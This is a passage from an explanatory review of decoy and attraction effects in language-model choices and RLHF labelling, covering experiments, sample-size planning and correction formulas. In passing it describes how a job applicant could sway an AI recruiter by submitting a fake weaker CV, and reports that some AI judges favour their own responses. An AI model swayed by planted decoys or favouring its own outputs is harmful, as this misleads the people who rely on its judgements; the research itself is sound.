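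Flan-T5 scored −18 for a different reason. Without a decoy, it chose the more expensive product nearly 100% of the time, so a decoy couldn't raise that share. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose it instead.

GPT-4 showed the largest effect. Adding a decoy raised the more expensive target's share by 38 points, well above the increases Frederick's group found when people saw numbers. The increase for cheaper targets was only 5 points and not statistically significant. OpenAI had not released a base version of GPT-4, so the researchers could not measure how much of the effect came from tuning.

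### Decoys among job candidates

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. In one example, nurse A has three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while nurse B has six and three. The decoy has two and five, so nurse A is better on both. The prompt described the two qualifications as equally important. They tested six occupations and averaged the results over every order of the candidates.

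The decoy raised the target's share for all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and for all but mechanical engineer with GPT-4. These shifts were not tiny, because with 600 GPT-4 answers per condition, a target that starts near 50% has to gain about seven points to pass the study's significance test.

They also tried every other position for the third candidate. A third candidate who was worse than only one of the other two generally helped that one. Candidates worse than both made little difference, as Rath and colleagues would expect. For mechanical engineers, GPT-4 did show the effect once the decoy had the same degree as the target. It also showed strong signs of a compromise effect.

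With GPT-3.5, a decoy candidate helped its target significantly more when both had the same gender, which the prompt conveyed only through "his" or "her". Gender gives the recruiter no information about skill, but sharing it makes two candidates look more alike. GPT-4 showed no consistent difference.

Valkanova and Yordanov then added a warning that explained the attraction effect, gave an example and advised the model how to avoid it. The warning did not significantly reduce the average effect in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or even reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for the other occupations. This warning was unreliable, but a test based on six occupations could miss a moderate improvement, so the result doesn't rule out that warnings can help.

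The researchers point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by submitting a fake, weaker CV alongside the real one. An outdated CV left in the files could trigger it by accident.

### People and their digital twins

A later paper, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), gave people and models the same choices and got a different result. The researchers made a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions and having it respond as that person. In one of the paper's 19 studies, 501 people and their twins chose printers, televisions and phone plans. Each made one choice from a pair, one from a set with a decoy and one from a set with an extreme option. The researchers wrote new product descriptions, so the model could not have seen them in training.

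People chose the target significantly more often when the decoy was present, while their twins chose it slightly less often. Adding an extreme option had no overall effect on how often people chose the middle option, although the compromise effect appeared among those who took longest to answer. The twins chose the middle option significantly less often when the extreme option was added.

Some of this difference may arise because the twins chose the target far more often than people did across all three kinds of set, which left less room for an increase. The fall in the middle option's share also doesn't show that the twins violated IIA, because an extreme option that attracts anyone will take some choices from the middle option. Still, the people in the study showed the attraction effect and the models imitating them did not, which is some evidence against the idea that language models copy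 human decoy effects.

### Did the models learn it from labels?

A model can show the effect without any training on human preferences. According to *Instructed to Bias*, Mistral-Instruct and Flan-T5 had only instruction tuning, with Flan-T5's data coming from standard language tasks, yet they had the largest positive scores in the table. Only the comparison between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 is relevant to RLHF. The score rose from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003 by 11 points for more expensive targets and 16 for cheaper ones, but OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained these models. When the researchers first gave DaVinci-003 an unrelated example question to show the format, its scores were 0 and 3, and neither was significant.

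Decoy effects in human labels also would not, by themselves, teach a language model to show decoy effects. Suppose a flawed third response makes labellers favour a full explanation over a checklist. The reward model scores each response separately, so it learns to score explanations higher. A language model trained on that reward will write more explanations, but this training does not teach it to favour a phone because a worse phone is next to it.

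Labels could also teach a decoy effect when the decoy is in the prompt, as when a user asks which of three phones to buy. A labeller influenced by the decoy may prefer the answer that recommends the target, even when comparing only two answers. Because the reward depends on the prompt as well as the response, the language model could learn to recommend targets. This would show that decoy products influence labellers, as we already know they influence consumers, but not that an extra response changes how labellers compare two others.

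Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, is another possible source. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two instruction datasets normally used with them, using three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The framing effect, in which the answer depends on how a question presents the same facts, averaged 0.52 and 0.47 in the two versions of OLMo, but 0.11 and 0.13 in the two versions of T5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Six models that other groups built from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same overall pattern.

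The grouping was loose, however. On a standard measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, sorting by base model scored 0.10 and sorting by instruction data scored 0.03. Some biases also changed with the random seed. Three copies of OLMo trained on the same data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for favouring the status quo. The two base models differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the text may not explain all of the difference between them. The decoy effect was not among the 32 biases, and none of the added training used preference labels. The experiment therefore makes pretraining a more plausible source of decoy effects, but can't rule out labels.

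Pretraining data includes writing about psychology experiments, so a model might favour the target because it was trained on reports that people do. Peng and colleagues found a pattern like this when they tested default options. They used the exact wording of a well-known experiment in which people were more likely to be organ donors if that was the default. The twins showed a large default effect, as in the published result, but the 600 people in the new study showed no significant effect. In a similar experiment on green energy, the researchers changed the names of the companies, and people showed a large effect while the twins showed no significant one. We would expect these results if the model recognised the well-known version, although the two tasks also differ in subject.

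Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether describing a bias to a model can make the model show it. They studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. After GPT-4o read an abstract reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, it weighed them about 1.8 times as heavily. After an abstract reporting a figure of 1.07, it weighed losses and gains almost equally. Qwen 2.5, an open model, shifted in the same direction but much less. In another study, both models followed the reported behaviour of 43 people about as closely as that of 10,583.

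The models copied loss aversion even when the text called it a bias. But the prompt for the abstracts told them to use only the information provided, so they may just have been following instructions. Reading a paper in a prompt also differs from training on it among billions of other pages, and Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test decoys. Their result suggests one reason why warning the AI recruiters had mixed effects, since the warning included an example of someone making the biased choice.

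Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the hiring results, because the jobs and candidates were new, though a model could still recognise the structure of the problem. A model might also show the effect without having copied it from people. Howes and colleagues argue that comparison with a decoy gives useful evidence to a chooser who is unsure what the options are worth, and this could apply to a language model too. None of these experiments compares copies of one model trained with and without decoy-affected labels, so a decoy effect in a tuned model is weak evidence of one in its labellers.

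### AI judges instead of labellers

A developer choosing between human and AI judges needs to know how large the decoy effect is in their task, whatever its source. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes CoBBLEr, a benchmark that tests for six biases in models acting as evaluators.

The survey reports that models often prefer whichever option comes first, and that some favour their own responses regardless of quality. The benchmark doesn't test for decoy effects, so a model could do well on it and still show them.

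The decoy tests above also differ from judging AI responses because they describe each option with a few attributes, usually numbers. The hiring prompt asked for a single-letter answer, and *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) uses the same format for its decoy test. An AI judge that reads long responses and reasons before deciding might behave differently. The closest evidence from text is Liu and He's finding that decoys changed models' credibility ratings more often than people's.

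Newer models and longer reasoning may not solve the problem. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a premium one. They varied the context, for example by describing the purchase as a treat or as an ordinary practical choice. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the context suggested pleasure rather than practicality. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to context, and reasoning sometimes made the four Qwen 3 models more sensitive.

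These choices had only two options, and the context was relevant in a way a decoy isn't, because someone buying a treat has a reason to pay more. But context had the most effect when the model's choice was least certain, and decoys should also distort close comparisons the most. Earlier items in the same prompt also shifted the answer to a later, neutral question. A developer who puts many comparisons into one prompt could therefore get something like the background contrast that Simonson and Tversky found in people.

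AI judges have a practical advantage over human labellers. A developer can show the judge each pair in a fresh prompt, once in each order, with no third response or earlier comparisons in the prompt. Doing the same with people would take a new labeller for every pair.

Removing decoys doesn't make an AI judge's choices match those of the people it replaces. Peng and colleagues found that AI twins, each imitating a specific person, predicted that person's choice 59% of the time in sets with a decoy. Guessing between the other two options would be right nearly half the time, because few people choose a decoy. That is a better baseline than the 33% they use, which assumes random guessing among all three options.

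An AI judge may itself have been trained with RLHF. If decoys led its labellers to overrate full explanations, the judge could overrate them too, even when it compares only two responses. A decoy test would not detect this, because the judge's preference would be the same with or without a third response.

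## How can the effect be measured and corrected?

To find out whether decoys affect its labels, a project would have to test the labellers themselves, with its usual prompts and instructions.

### A test that a labelling project could run

For each prompt, the project needs two responses, A and B, that labellers choose about equally often, and a slightly worse version of each. Some labellers see only A and B, some also see the worse version of A, and the rest also see the worse version of B. The project assigns labellers to these groups at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the third response. Each labeller should judge a prompt only once, because people may repeat an earlier answer, as Huber and colleagues suspected their students did. The order of the responses on the screen should also be random.

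Before the main test, labellers who won't take part in it should compare each decoy with its target and, separately, with the competitor. A good decoy loses to its target almost every time but wins about half of its comparisons with the competitor, as Rath and colleagues' theory requires. If labellers can't tell a decoy from its target, the decoy is a near-duplicate, and the test would measure the similarity effect. Without this check, finding no effect might only mean that the labellers didn't notice the decoy's flaw.

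The project also needs fresh judgements of A and B alone. If it selects pairs that split evenly in a small pilot, some of those even splits will be due to chance, so the pilot's 50% is not a reliable baseline.

How many judgements the test needs depends on the size of the effect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

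where $n$ is the number of judgements in each group, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares to tell apart. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five.

| Measure | Groups compared | Shares to tell apart | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of all choices | No decoy, decoy near A | 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
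| A's share of all choices | No decoy, decoy near A | 50% and 51% | 39,000 |
| A's share among people who chose A or B | No decoy, decoy near A | 50% and 58% | 650 |
| A's share among people who chose A or B | Decoy near B, decoy near A | 42% and 58% | 160 |

The first, third and fourth rows describe the earlier illustration, in which a decoy near A leaves A with 55% of the choices, B with 40% and the decoy with 5%. The first row is a test of regularity and the third is a test of IIA, which needs fewer judgements because A's lead over B grows by more than A's share of all choices does.

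Comparing the two decoy groups with each other takes even fewer labels, because the decoys shift choices in opposite directions, which doubles the difference. Both groups also see three responses, so a habit of favouring the top of a longer list can't explain the result. But this comparison can't show whether A's share rose above its level when annotators see only the pair, so the project still needs the group that sees no decoy.

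Detecting a shift of one percentage point, about what Devine and colleagues found among wine shoppers, would take nearly as many judgements per group as there are samples in HelpSteer3-Preference. Few projects would pay for that. If decoys near A raised A's share by a point and decoys near B lowered it by a point, comparing those two groups would take about 9,800 judgements in each.

These figures assume that the judgements are independent. If each labeller stays in one group and gives 20 judgements, and 5% of the variation in choices comes from lasting differences between labellers, the numbers in the table roughly double. The project can avoid most of this increase by giving each labeller a mixture of the three versions across different prompts. It should also use many prompts, since even a thousand judgements about a single prompt would reveal little about others.

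A fourth group could see A and B with an equally good rewording of A. In Eickhoff's experiment, document B may have gained only because another document resembled it. If the rewording helps A as much as the flawed version does, resemblance is the more likely explanation. If only the flawed version helps, the labellers are responding to A being better than something else on the screen.

The same test costs much less with an AI judge that reports probabilities, because researchers can compare odds without collecting thousands of choices. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* describes a preregistered test of one such model, which returns a probability for each option in steps of 0.01. Existing human votes may also help. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) concerns failures of the softmax assumption in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models'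 answers. Such votes can reveal odds that don't multiply as the assumption requires, but not how a third answer on the screen would affect voters' choices.

### Changing what labellers see

The simplest remedy for larger choice sets is to remove near-duplicates before labelling. With only one response of each kind, similar responses cannot split the vote. Many decoys would disappear too, since a decoy resembles its target. But a similarity score based on wording might treat the full tap explanation and the copy with a missing step as duplicates, and the project might keep the flawed one. Labellers could compare those two versions as a separate pair. Clone-robust weighting would not require removing any responses.

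A project that wants larger sets can remove the near-duplicate error by including equal numbers of each kind of response. It can balance decoys by showing flawed explanations as often as flawed checklists, but the errors cancel only if both kinds of decoy are equally persuasive. The project also has to decide which kinds to balance, and a set with equal numbers of explanations and checklists may still contain three cautious answers and one bold one.

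Splitting full rankings into pairs avoids the near-duplicate error, and the developer can also use the rankings to check for decoy effects without collecting new data. The developer can see whether explanations rank above checklists more often when the set also contains a worse explanation. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the prompts that lead a model to write several explanations may be better suited to explanations.

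Decoys should matter most when labellers choosing from a larger set are closely split between the two leading responses. In those cases, the project could show the two responses alone to different labellers. The new labels should replace the old ones, because pooling them would keep some of the decoy's effect. If a decoy produced a split of 55 to 40 and 100 new labels split evenly, the pooled split would be 105 to 90, and the error in the reward gap would fall only from 0.32 to 0.15.

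The project has to choose these pairs without favouring either response, because asking again only when the explanation wins would introduce a new bias. Its definition of a close call also has to be broad, because a decoy can make one of two evenly matched responses look modestly better. If the project records which third response the first labellers saw, it can also use the second round to keep a running estimate of the decoy effect.

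### Training labellers

Labellers might also learn to choose the way the reward model assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a delivery game. A vehicle loses one point per move, and gains one per coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short routes.

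The researchers tried to steer people towards one of two formulas for choosing between routes. Under the first, people prefer the route that earns more points. Under the second, they prefer the route with better decisions, even if the reward for those decisions comes later.

In an experiment with 39 to 43 people per condition, showing people each route's score under one of the formulas moved their choices significantly towards that formula. Developers couldn't do this in a real project, because they don't know the reward they are trying to learn. The remaining experiments, with nine or ten people per condition, tested more practical methods.

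| Method | Towards the points formula | Towards the decisions formula |
|---|---|---|
| Teach people to calculate the score | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Teach them in one game, then test them in another | Significant shift | No shift |
| Ask about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making" | Small but significant shift | No significant shift |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation tired people out before they reached the second game. They also note that untrained people already chose largely by the quality of the decisions, which left less room for improvement. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither reworded question had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one shifted people towards a formula it wasn't meant to favour.

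Choices that fit a formula better didn't always produce a better reward. According to the paper's conclusion, all the training improved the learned reward, but the choices of people who learned the points formula and stayed in the same game led to a worse one. The significance tests compare individual choices, so the habits of one or two people could have influenced the results of the smaller experiments.

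None of these people saw a third option or judged any text, and the rules of the game gave them a standard for correct choices, which labellers of AI responses usually lack. The results make it plausible that instructing labellers, for example, to "compare A and B directly before you choose" would change how they use a third response, but don't show that it would help. A warning about decoys had unreliable effects on AI recruiters. A project could test the instruction by giving it to half of the labellers in the experiment above.

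### Formulas that let similar responses compete

A developer can also keep the labels and change the formula, though many choose not to. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes a softmax reward model that lets the labeller reject every response and measures each reward relative to that outside option. The paper keeps IIA as a tolerable approximation for a single prompt, but notes that related responses would need a richer model.

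Nested logit, a standard model in economics, sorts options into groups. A person first picks a group and then a response within it:

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{V_g^{\lambda}}{\sum_h V_h^{\lambda}} \times \frac{e^{r_A/\lambda}}{V_g}, \qquad V_g = \sum_{j \in g} e^{r_j/\lambda}$$

Here $g$ is the group that contains A, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how separate the responses within a group are. When $\lambda$ is 1, this is the softmax model. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, a group counts as a single option as good as its best member. A group of $k$ equally good responses is chosen as often as $k^{\lambda}$ separate responses of the same quality.

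In the grid experiment by Bobu and colleagues, three similar paths attracted people about as much as 1.3 separate paths would, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.24. To measure how much an extra copy adds, a developer would need to know which responses belong to the same group and have people's choices from sets with different numbers of responses from each group. The formula then gives each response a single reward, $r_A$, to use in training. For two responses from different groups, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

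Mixed logit assumes that people differ. If a share $w_t$ of people have taste $t$, then

$$P(A \mid S) = \sum_t w_t \frac{e^{r_{t,A}}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_{t,j}}}$$

Other versions use a continuous range of tastes. Each person's choices satisfy IIA even though the population's combined choices don't. In the Oppenheimer example, adding more informative answers would split the choices of the 70% who want an informative answer, but it wouldn't change the choices of the 30% who want a concise one.

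Pairwise choices from unidentified people can't reveal these tastes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that a developer needs rankings of at least three responses to recover the mix of preferences. For example, suppose the responses are two explanations and a checklist. Every pair splits 50–50 if everyone chooses at random, but also if half of people prefer explanations, half prefer checklists, and nobody cares which explanation they get. Full rankings distinguish these cases, because the checklist comes second a third of the time when people choose at random and never when they are split. Recording who made each choice should also help, since many choices by one person reveal that person's taste.

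Mixed logit gives each response a reward for every taste, so the developer has to combine them. Suppose 60% of people prefer the checklist by a reward gap of 2 and 40% prefer the explanation by a gap of 4. The explanation's average reward is higher by 0.4, but the checklist would win 54% of pairwise choices. Averaging the rewards would therefore train the language model to favor the explanation, while using the predicted winner would train it to favor the checklist.

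Bobu and colleagues' own method, LESS, doesn't need groups. It divides each option's weight by its total similarity to everything in the set. For a finite set of responses, this gives

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_A}/D_A}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}/D_j}, \qquad D_A = \sum_{j \in S} s(A, j)$$

where $s$ is 1 for identical responses and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Three identical responses each have a $D$ of 3, so together they count as one. In a pair, both responses have the same $D$, which cancels and leaves the Bradley-Terry model. LESS therefore needs choices from larger sets and a good measure of similarity, and it gives one reward per response.

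LESS helps only if people treat similar options as one. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of choices under LESS and another 1,200 under the softmax model, then used both models to infer the reward from each set. Each model worked better on the choices it had generated.

They also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The researchers inferred what people wanted by comparing each demonstration with a random sample of other possible movements. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the softmax model with one person's demonstration and a small sample. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the softmax model. It isn't clear whether it was also less accurate, but the result is a reason for caution about using LESS in RLHF, which pools labels from many people.

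### Why these formulas don't correct a decoy

Correcting for near-duplicates can make a decoy error worse. The next table applies each formula to the Oppenheimer example, where the majority is 70%, and to the illustration in which a decoy near A takes 5% of the choices. Each figure is the predicted share who would choose the majority's kind in the first example, or A in the second, from a pair.

| Formula | Three near-duplicates against one | Decoy near A |
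|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 70% | 50% |
| Softmax | 44% | 58% |
| Nested logit, λ close to 0 | 70% | 60% |
| Mixed logit, if people who chose the decoy prefer A to B | 70% | 60% |
| LESS, similarity of 1 for the near-duplicates and 0.9 for A and the decoy | 70% | 72% |

Nested and mixed logit credit the decoy's 5% to A. Under LESS, the decoy's presence reduces A's weight by almost half, so A's reward must be very high to explain its 55% share. The fitted reward gap is 0.96, three times the softmax error, because the similarity measure doesn't capture the flaw that makes the decoy worse. Bobu and colleagues warn that LESS relies on choosing the right features in advance. A measure based on wording would often fail in this way.

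Nested and mixed logit also can't represent the attraction effect, since both describe a mix of people with fixed rankings, and the choices of such a group always satisfy regularity. *DeepHalo* (2026), which introduces a neural network for predicting choices, makes the same point about this family of models.

### Networks that read the whole choice set

In the networks that Pfannschmidt and colleagues designed, a response's score can depend on everything beside it. Their first design adds a score for the response alone to the average support it gets from the others:

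$$U(A, S) = U_0(A) + \frac{1}{|S|-1} \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq A} U_1(A, j)$$

In their example, option a gets support of 0.7 from b, 0.5 from c and 0.1 from d, while b gets 0.2 from a, 0.8 from c and 0.9 from d. With $U_0$ at zero, a beats b by 0.6 to 0.5 when c is the third option, but b beats a by 0.55 to 0.4 when d is the third option. A decoy would be a response that supports its target much more than it supports the competitor.

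The second design turns each response into a list of numbers, averages the lists across the set, and scores each response together with that average. The researchers trained both designs on rankings and compared them with networks that score each item separately.

| Task | Best network that scores items separately | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank five points by distance from the most central one | 68% | 76% | 90% |
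| Rank five points by how much each adds to the set | 68% | 80% | 92% |
| Rank regions of a photograph by depth | 80.2% | 81.3% | 81.4% |

Each percentage is the share of pairs that a network ordered correctly. In the first two tasks, the correct order depends on the whole set by design, so the large gains show only that the networks can learn such a rule. The gain on real photographs was about one percentage point. None of the tasks involved human choices. A follow-up paper, *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019), acknowledges that nobody yet knows which context effects these networks can capture.

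To learn a decoy effect, a network would need many sets in which similar pairs appear beside different third responses, ideally ones the developer assigned at random. It would then have to produce a single reward for RLHF. The data don't determine $U_0$, which seems the obvious candidate. If a developer added 1 to $U_0$ for every explanation and subtracted 1 from the support that explanations get from each of the other responses, every prediction would stay the same.

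The model in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation* (2019) has a similar difficulty. It gives each item several utilities that don't depend on the set, compares them with a reference point for the set, and combines the results using weights that also depend on the set. To turn those utilities into one reward, a developer has to choose which set's weights to use. With any of these networks, the practical solution is to score every response against one fixed list of alternatives, but the rewards then depend on its contents.

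### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Bradley-Terry model but trust some labels less than others. They multiply the reward gap by a reliability coefficient, which they call $\beta$ (a different quantity from the penalty weight in RLHF):

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A - r_B)}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

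$D$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the labeller's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Trust in the label, $\beta$, falls as $D$ rises past the threshold $\theta$, and the steepness $k$ controls how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30, so $\beta$ was 0.95 when $D$ was 0.3 and 0.05 when $D$ was 0.5.

Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases. CogBias, from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), has tests for 30 biases, with 1,000 versions of each. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias, and reduced each question to one unbiased and one biased answer.

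The researchers simulated biased labellers instead of using human ones, recording the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the unbiased one. They trained reward models on these labels, then used the reward models to tune Mistral-7B, a small open model.

| Model | Unbiased answers, CogBias | Unbiased answers, BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 42.4% | About 41% |
| Tuned with the same β for every label | About 1.8% | About 10% |
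| Tuned with β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The improvement over the untuned model was significant on CogBias but not on BRU, which had only 21 test questions. With five biased labels for each unbiased one, the method still reached 53.5% on CogBias, and its score on a separate truthfulness test barely changed.

The collapse to 1.8% is unsurprising, since three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer and a fixed $\beta$ only rescales the reward. The method reverses this when the judge gives the single unbiased label more influence than the three biased ones combined. Much of the improvement therefore depends on the judge recognising the better answer. For the 21 biases on which the judge was over 85% accurate, tuning with its estimates produced a share of unbiased answers at least 80 percentage points higher than tuning with a fixed $\beta$. For the four on which it was below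 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of $\beta$, but not with a reward model trained directly on the judge's choices. That comparison would have shown how much the labels contributed.

Neither dataset tests the attraction, compromise or similarity effect. Malberg and colleagues chose their 30 biases mainly by how often management research mentions them, and did not include these three.

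The method would also be hard to adapt to decoys. A judge can recognise some mistakes from the answer alone, such as rating a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A labeller's preference for a full explanation over a checklist shows no such mistake. Even a judge that saw the whole choice set could detect a decoy, but not whether it changed the labeller's mind.

Horter and colleagues tested something similar on BRU. When $\beta$ depended only on whether the question invited a bias, and not on which answer the labeller chose, the tuned model gave unbiased answers 9.4% of the time. But every BRU question invites a bias, so the judge had no clean questions to favour, whereas a labelling project would have some. If one set in five contains a decoy near A, giving those labels a $\beta$ of 0.1 reduces the error in the reward gap from 0.06 to less than 0.01.

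If every set contained the decoy, the same change would backfire. A fitted preference of 58% from labellers with a $\beta$ of 0.1 implies a reward gap of 3.2 instead of 0.32, because labellers that unreliable would choose A that often only if it were far better. Leaving out the affected labels would be safer.

### Which choice counts as the true preference?

Every correction moves the reward towards some standard. Horter and colleagues use the preference that a person would express without the bias. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism, but argue that they do so only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence works best where there is a right answer by logic or arithmetic. When a decoy changes someone's choice, neither the choice made with it nor the one made without it is illogical by itself, so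 a developer who wants to correct the effect has to decide which to trust.

The developer also has to decide whose choices to count. *AllotNet* (2026), which models judgements about how to distribute humanitarian aid, warns that a single reward fitted to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. It proposes learning several sets of priorities instead and using known facts about each case to weight them. This keeps disagreements visible, but when a chatbot can give only one answer, someone still has to choose the priorities.

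The obvious baseline for measuring a decoy's effect is the choice people make when shown only responses A and B. It is easy to collect, and no third response is present to influence it. But a pair is also a choice set, and labellers' choices can depend on what they saw earlier. Chatbot users usually see only one answer, so no choice set matches their situation exactly. Another reasonable baseline would be how often people prefer A to B, averaged over the third responses a model normally produces, although this would change whenever the model did.

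A decoy may also give labellers useful information. If the flawed tap explanation helps them notice a step that A includes and B lacks, adjusting their choices to match those made with only A and B shown would make the reward model worse.

A labelling project could check for this by adding a group of labellers who see only A and B, with a note listing the steps each response includes. If they favour A as much as the labellers who saw the decoy, the decoy probably drew attention to something that matters, and the developer has a reason to keep the shift. If they still split evenly, the labels collected without the decoy are the better guide.
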